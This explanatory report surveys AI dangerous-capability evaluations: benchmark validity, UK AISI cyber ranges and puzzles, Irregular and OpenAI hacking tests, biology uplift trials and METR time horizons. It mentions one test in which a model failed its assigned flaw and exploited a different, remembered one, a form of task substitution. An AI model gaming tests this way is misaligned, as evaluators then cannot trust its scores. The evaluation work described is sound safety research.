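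A single number leaves out variation that may be decisive for a particular danger. Suppose an index and a benchmark have a correlation of 0.9, which is very high. The index then explains 81% of the variation in the benchmark's scores, but the typical error in predicting a score is still 44% of the scores' standard deviation, or about 9 points if the standard deviation is 20. Correlations also tend to be weaker among models of similar overall ability, which are often the ones a developer needs to compare.

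In 2025, Epoch found that some of the remaining variation follows a second dimension, which it called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it. These models were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Two models with the same index could therefore differ in the skills that an attack requires. Developers can also create such differences on purpose. For example, removing dangerous biology from a model's training data could lower its biology score while barely changing its overall index.

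*Atari-5* had the same limitation with the hard-exploration games. The correlations among language-model benchmarks describe the models and tests that researchers happened to include. These correlations are a good reason to expect a more capable model to be more dangerous in general, but they can't rule out a particular danger.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

High correlations also do not prove that each benchmark measures the ability it is named after. If better models score higher on nearly everything, a poorly designed test of "reasoning" will still rank them in roughly the expected order.

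*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About half aimed to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining them clearly. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a small lead was due to luck.

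In a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also from 2025, Eriksson and colleagues reached similar conclusions from about 100 studies that criticised benchmarking practices. Besides tests that did not measure what they were said to measure, they found problems with how researchers documented their data and with incentives to chase high scores. Because the review collected criticisms, it shows which problems recur but not what share of benchmarks has them.

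Neither review found benchmark scores meaningless. A vague definition matters more for some uses than others. Someone choosing a model for office work can try several and see which one helps, but a developer relying on a low score to rule out a danger has no such check. If a test of attack skills also requires answers in an unusual format, a model may fail because of the format, and the developer could mistake that for evidence of safety.

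## Cyberattack tests on single challenges and on whole operations

Taking over a computer network usually requires a long series of steps that call for different skills. Testers can give a model short puzzles that each test one or two skills, or have it attempt the whole operation on a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does both. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's newly announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level puzzles, took over one simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and failed to take over a second. By December, two newer models were taking over a better-defended network in every completed attempt.

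### Puzzles with a hidden flag

In a "capture the flag" challenge, testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system that has a weakness. The model must find the weakness and use it to reach the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either returns the right flag or doesn't.

AISI's full set has 96 of these puzzles. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the make-up of a 70-puzzle subset that it uses to compare old models with new ones:

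| Level | Experience typically needed | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Few of the puzzles are at expert level, so a model that failed all of those and solved the rest would still score 89% on this subset.

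AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* avoids this by reporting each level separately. Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert-level puzzle. Mythos Preview's 73% is an average over five attempts at each puzzle, with up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. This average can't show whether the model fails the same puzzles every time.

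### Networks that take 32 steps to conquer

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. Experts build a set of connected machines and arrange weaknesses in them so that each step of the attack makes the next one possible. The model starts with access to the network, so the test skips the initial break-in.

The main range in the April tests, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt.

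When every model fails a task this long, a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how far each one got. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the institute builds these tests, describes splitting a task into checkpoints and using automatic graders to find where an agent gets stuck. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed 16 steps on average, more than any other model before Mythos Preview.

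### Three headlines from the April tests

AISI published several figures for Mythos Preview. Someone writing a headline could have picked any of these:

| Possible headline figure | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Success on expert-level puzzles | 73% | Whether the model can combine its skills in a long attack |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | 22 of 32 steps (69%) | That most attempts failed to take over the network |
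| Full takeovers of The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | How far the other seven attempts got |

None of the three shows that the model failed on Cooling Tower.

The average of 22 steps describes a typical attempt poorly. Three attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, a little over halfway. The steps also differ in difficulty and harm, so completing 69% of them doesn't mean doing 69% of the work or damage of a full attack. An intruder who gets 18 steps into a real network might already have stolen something valuable, but a count of full takeovers would treat that attempt as a failure.

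The takeover rate is also imprecise. With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

The puzzle score is a poor predictor of the result on the network. If the model had an independent 73% chance of success at each of the 32 steps, it would complete the whole chain about once in 24,000 attempts. It actually did so three times in ten, probably because most of the steps are easier than an expert puzzle and because the model can retry a step that fails.

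Two models with similar puzzle scores can also get different distances through a network. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four puzzle levels, but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the puzzles but fell behind a weaker model, Sonnet 4.5, on The Last Ones. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than puzzles. It also cannot tell from them whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for one step or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

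Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is only weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. Similarly, early agents' zeros on Montezuma's Revenge didn't measure how well they could play the later rooms.

### How quickly the failures disappeared

Anthropic soon gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

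The improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, ten attempts with each would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because three takeovers prove that the newer version can complete that range. The earlier failures could not have proved that the model was incapable of it.

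The choice of version also affects a dispute about how exceptional the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results fit that view for the first version, since GPT-5.5 also took over The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, but GPT-5.5 did worse than the newer version.

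AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

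| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
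| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Whenever a model failed to complete a range in these tests, another model completed it within eight months. In the last case, the rate of full completions jumped from 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for its successor, so anyone who tracked only that rate would have had no intermediate result to warn them.

The Zero Energy attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) takes the costs from AISI's technical report. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a time about a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's median, perhaps that of its fastest run. A company planning its defences might well want to know the fastest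 time, but readers could easily mistake it for the usual one.

### What the simulations leave out

In April, AISI concluded from The Last Ones only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended" company systems by itself once it had access to the network. The ranges had no defenders watching for intruders and no defensive software, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

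Zero Energy filled some of these gaps. It ran automated protection on its machines, but as Zorz notes, no person or AI system responded to the attack. Several other features made the network easier to attack than a real one with the same design. AISI had to turn off some built-in Windows protections, the software lacked recent security updates, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

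A test by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, suggests why the missing defenders matter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates for three kinds of short challenge:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Plain average of the three | 77% | 84% |

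The average rises by seven points, but evasion, the ability to get past defences unnoticed, barely changes. Evasion is the skill a model needs least on a range where nobody responds to alarms. Active defenders would therefore probably make a real operation harder for GPT-6 Astra than Zero Energy was, though none of these tests measured how much harder. GPT-6.2 Astra may also be better at evasion than its predecessor.

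Some of the omissions make the simulation harder than real life. Zero Energy has no real users for an attacker to deceive, and none of the old, forgotten equipment that builds up in a working company. AISI also acknowledges that a larger budget, better tools or a person steering the model could improve the results. A criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can try many and move on from any that notice the attack. The missing defenders are therefore a good reason to doubt that a model could break into a particular well-guarded network, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could find some network to break into.

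### One total for 226 challenges

Irregular's largest test, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware instead of simulations, and Irregular does not plant any weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%. Irregular also reports success by predicted difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
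| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges barely affects its overall score, which would rise only from 38% to 39% if they were left out. But seven failures are too few to rule out some ability at that level. A model with a one-in-three chance at each challenge would fail all seven about 6% of the time.

The labels are also an imperfect guide to difficulty. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so challenges that people expect to be difficult for a model may not be.

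Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one case, GPT-6 Astra broke into a browser's software, but Irregular had switched off a protection that would normally have contained the attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that the model succeeded in the company's own tests on a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI let the model search the web and run up to 64 helper agents. Its experts supervised but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, the model broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. OpenAI then asked it to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

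The results don't contradict each other, because the two sets of tests used different targets and "hardened" may not have meant the same thing in both. But a developer who had seen only the model's score of zero on Irregular's Elite challenges might have concluded that the model couldn't succeed against such targets. OpenAI, which also had its own results, classified the model as Critical.

The results of Irregular's third set of tests, ten long attack scenarios, can also be summarized in two ways. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The first figure better reflects the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

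### What developers do with puzzles that models have mastered

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, still had sections on capture-the-flag challenges and on CVE-Bench, another benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI had used both to judge whether a model reached High. By September, it had retired them as saturated, meaning that scores were too close to 100% to separate the best models, and replaced them with four public benchmarks, two internal ones and the expert-led tests.

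Some of the replacement tests left almost no room for higher scores from the start. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which covers 41 known software flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The benchmark allows five attempts per flaw and gives full credit if any of them produces a complete attack, so a model that scores 100% has succeeded at least once on every flaw but may have failed on other attempts.

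One task shows why OpenAI suspected the model remembered some answers from training. The model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. GPT-6 Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's updated version of the test, which was built from recently disclosed flaws. This is good evidence that memory doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's lead.

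SRE-Bench, which was new to the September card, tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. It used privately written programs so that models couldn't rely on memorised answers. With four tries at each challenge, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A third new test, in which models try to break software similar to what OpenAI uses in its internal systems, leaves more room for scores to rise. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

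AISI has kept its old puzzles but limits models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt when it compares them over time. The limit lowers scores so that AISI can still use the puzzles to tell models apart, though AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. Even with the limit, the newer Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest puzzles on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the limit.

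Each approach has a drawback. When a developer retires a benchmark, outsiders can no longer compare older and newer models on one series of scores. A token limit preserves the series, but a low score may then reflect the limit rather than the model's ability. Such scores are acceptable for measuring a trend, but a developer should not use them to argue that a model is safe.

### Strengths that a total can hide

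A total can hide a strength as well as a failure. GPT-6 Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets (45%) in OpenAI's test of software like its own. OpenAI's results by type of target show that the model broke four of the five runtimes (programs that execute other programs' code), five of the fourteen parsers (which read files) and one of the three proxies (which control outgoing connections). OpenAI surrounds its own runtimes with further layers of protection. Five runtimes are a small sample, but anyone relying on a runtime to contain the model should give more weight to the four out of five than to the 45%.

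A count of solved challenges also treats every success alike. Irregular reports that one flaw GPT-6 Astra found during FrontierCyber, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app with permission to read text messages change or delete them. Another, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker who could reach a vulnerable server over the network run commands on it and access its data. That flaw affected even the latest release at the time. The database flaw is far more dangerous, but any solved challenge adds the same 0.4 percentage points to the total.

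While working on the recently disclosed flaws in OpenAI's updated test, GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. The test measures how often an attack succeeds, so the score alone doesn't show that the model found and used new flaws.

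## Biology tests on paper and in the laboratory

Testers can let an AI model carry out a cyberattack by itself on a simulated network. They can't safely have it make a biological weapon, and a person would have to do much of the work by hand. Developers have therefore relied mostly on written questions, along with a few trials of uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with ordinary resources such as web search. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test. But that summer, novices who could use o3 and other leading models completed a set of laboratory tasks about as rarely as novices who had only the internet.

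### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025, covers laboratory methods and how to work out why an experiment went wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question lists between 4 and 10 statements. An answer counts only if it picks out all the true statements and none of the false ones. Experts averaged 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and permission to use anything except language models and colleagues.

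That figure makes the experts look worse than they were. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, with each judgment independent, would get a seven-statement question completely right only 21% of the time (0.8^7). Someone who is right 90% of the time would score 48%. A model can therefore score twice as high as an expert while being only somewhat more reliable on each statement.

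The comparison with experts was demanding because it used questions from each virologist's own speciality. According to METR (2026), until o3 outscored 94% of these virologists, developers could cite models' below-expert scores on biology benchmarks as evidence against a serious risk. Developers could no longer make that argument once models outscored experts on most of these benchmarks, but the high scores did not show that the models could help a novice in a laboratory.

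Newer models still do well on the VCT. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places Beam among the highest scorers, though only on the 107 questions without images. The report describes the test as measuring knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of practical uplift, which took place between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions, with an equipped laboratory, harmless materials and no instructions beyond the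 goal of each task. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The first group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last few weeks of the study. The filters that normally block dangerous requests were off.

The trial had five tasks, three of which (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) made up the core sequence. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three. Four people with language models and five without them did. The percentages for single tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

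| Task | Internet only | With language models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

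Every interval includes 1, which would mean no difference between the groups.

### What the trial could and couldn't rule out

The main result is too imprecise to show whether the models helped. Its interval is compatible with anything from language models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people in the language-model group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

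The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A doubling would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, an increase most people would consider important.

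The trial did rule out some large effects. Before the results came out, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without a language model and 27% with one, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial's interval for the gain runs from −10 to +7 points, which excludes that forecast. The forecast was too high in percentage points mainly because so few people in either group succeeded. It could still be right as a ratio, because it implies that language models multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval for the ratio.

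The results for single tasks lean towards a modest benefit. People with language models completed the cell culture task about six days sooner than the internet group. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with language models succeeded at it, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. This difference is statistically significant by the usual test, but the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the language-model group reached the stage. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late stage of a task has also passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons are not independent.

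After seeing the data, the researchers designed an analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that language models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The success rates on the separate tasks would have been a poor guide to the main outcome. Multiplying the three core rates gives a predicted completion rate of 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the language-model group. The actual rates were several times higher, and the internet group had the higher one. The predictions were too low because success was concentrated in a few capable people, and nobody could start virus production without first succeeding at cell culture.

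### A large effect on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues call this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose to about three and a half times its original level.

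The novices with language models did better than the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The table shows results for the VCT and two similar tests, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with language models | Experts without language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
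| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Not stated | 25% | 33% |

The models available were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, and several were identical, so newer models can't explain the large difference in results. The tasks, the people and the measure all differed.

| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices, some with experience of testing language models | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
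| Time | Up to 13 hours on a task | Up to 156 hours in total |
| Task | Answer questions or write code | Carry out experiments by hand |
| Measure | Accuracy of the answers | Whether the cells, DNA or virus met a set standard |

The type of test probably matters most. On a written test, participants can hand in the model's answer as their own, and the text of many responses suggests that people did. Such a study therefore partly measures how well the model does on the test. The best models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model got 49% by itself, about twice what the novices scored with help. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the model's instructions, even when they are correct.

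Uplift also depends on what the comparison group has. On one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key research paper. The internet group scored 58% and the language-model group 53%, so the benefit disappeared. The researchers suspect this was because participants only had to interpret the paper, not find it, but they also made mistakes in running this task that make the result less reliable. They suggest that, across the whole study, the models may have helped more by correcting major errors than by gathering information. The written results come from only ten people, who each answered many questions.

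### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Hong and colleagues suggest that written benchmarks overstate how much models help novices. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also hard to convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

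The trial may equally have understated what the models could do. Participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, even though the work included judging cells by eye. A determined person might put in much more effort.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans gave a third explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks. They looked at the DNA assembly task, where participants had to choose materials and a method before starting any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had a workable plan, so the success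 rate among people with such a plan was 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

Choosing the materials was a purely computational step, and the models had often given wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task. That is 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a workable plan in 2025 may also have been better at the practical work. Even so, it shows that a model could provide substantial uplift on this task without teaching anyone manual skills.

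### Skilled users and newer models

A trial with novices can't show how much language models help people with laboratory experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms, because they start from a higher level, but that even a modest improvement in their abilities could matter more. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user and warns against directly comparing estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

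*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested practical judgment by giving models the records of 20 real research projects up to a certain point and asking what to do next. It marked their answers against what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though their responses to a one-sentence hint showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. An experienced scientist could supply that hint and a novice probably couldn't, so the same model may be much more useful to the scientist.

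*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory methods. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. These scores leave much more room for improvement than the comparison with virologists suggested. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces another new benchmark, gives a possible reason. Many older tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations.

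Laboratory trials have not kept up with these models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. For now, the best laboratory evidence is about models more than a year old.

### Safeguards decided before the evidence was in

Anthropic had to decide how to protect Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month before the laboratory trial began. It had run trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, lists a ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for a smaller model, Sonnet 4, alongside attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help. Zhang and colleagues say the uplift results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. When Anthropic announced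 the decision, it said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its danger threshold, though it had not established that it had.

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Participants in the laboratory trial could use Opus 4, so the trial is relevant to whether Anthropic overreacted. It makes a very large benefit to novices less likely. But it did not rule out a ratio of 2.5, it did not test experts, and its results appeared nine months after Anthropic had to choose. While waiting for such a trial, a developer would have had to hold the model back or release it with weaker protection.

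The trial led several people to lower their estimates of the danger somewhat, according to METR's account, which was written by one of the trial's senior authors. Forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together once respondents had seen the results and each other's predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters expected that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The risk would rise much less than the uplift, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

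METR recommends that developers build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, since good ones take months to develop. It also proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the written tests that developers use for each new model are still a reasonable guide. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives as the cost of LAB-Bench, a written biology benchmark. The proposal works only if a developer can act on a worrying result. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

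## Time horizon and perplexity as single measures of capability

The cyberattack and biology tests each measure one kind of ability, while two other measures are meant to sum up a model's general ability in one number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to limit how capable AI becomes. The time horizon has tracked the pace of progress well, but METR's tasks are now too easy to give reliable figures for the best models. Perplexity doesn't capture abilities that models gain late in training.

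### From human working times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. They calculated it in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. (One very slow attempt distorts a geometric mean less than an ordinary average.)
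2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 1:

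| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 9 hours | 10% |

If we require 80% success instead of 50%, this model's horizon shrinks from an hour to 15 minutes. A steeper curve makes the difference smaller. If β were 2, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

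Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs a high success rate, but an attacker who can keep trying may not. If attempts were independent, the model in the example would have an even chance of completing a 14-hour task at least once in ten tries. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that real attempts are far from independent. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could therefore let it solve about two thirds of these tasks, but probably not many more.

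### The original results

The 2025 study used 170 tasks from three sets:

| Task set | Tasks | Time people need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Difficult engineering work for machine-learning research |

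METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, to measure the tasks' lengths. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 of the HCAST tasks themselves.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, reached 110 minutes. Over this period, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon was shorter but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling about every 204 days.

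### Where METR's tasks stop

METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if its tasks include some that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. In January 2026 it released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, but a month later it described even this set as "nearly saturated". The set had only 228 tasks to cover work lasting from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took over 30 hours, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a note on its methods.

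The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

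The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizons. The standard curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR found that, for recent models, reasonable alternatives reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35% and increased the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both of these maximum changes applied to the same model, a fivefold gap between the two horizons would shrink to less than twofold.

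Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. It estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a steady relationship. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore has to improve far less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

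METR published a further update on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measurement is also becoming harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. It gives the doubling time as four months, down from about seven in the 2025 study.

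The open-ended tasks produced weaker results. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

### What the horizon leaves out

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but quite different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model with a two-hour horizon on METR's tasks could have a horizon of minutes or days on other work.

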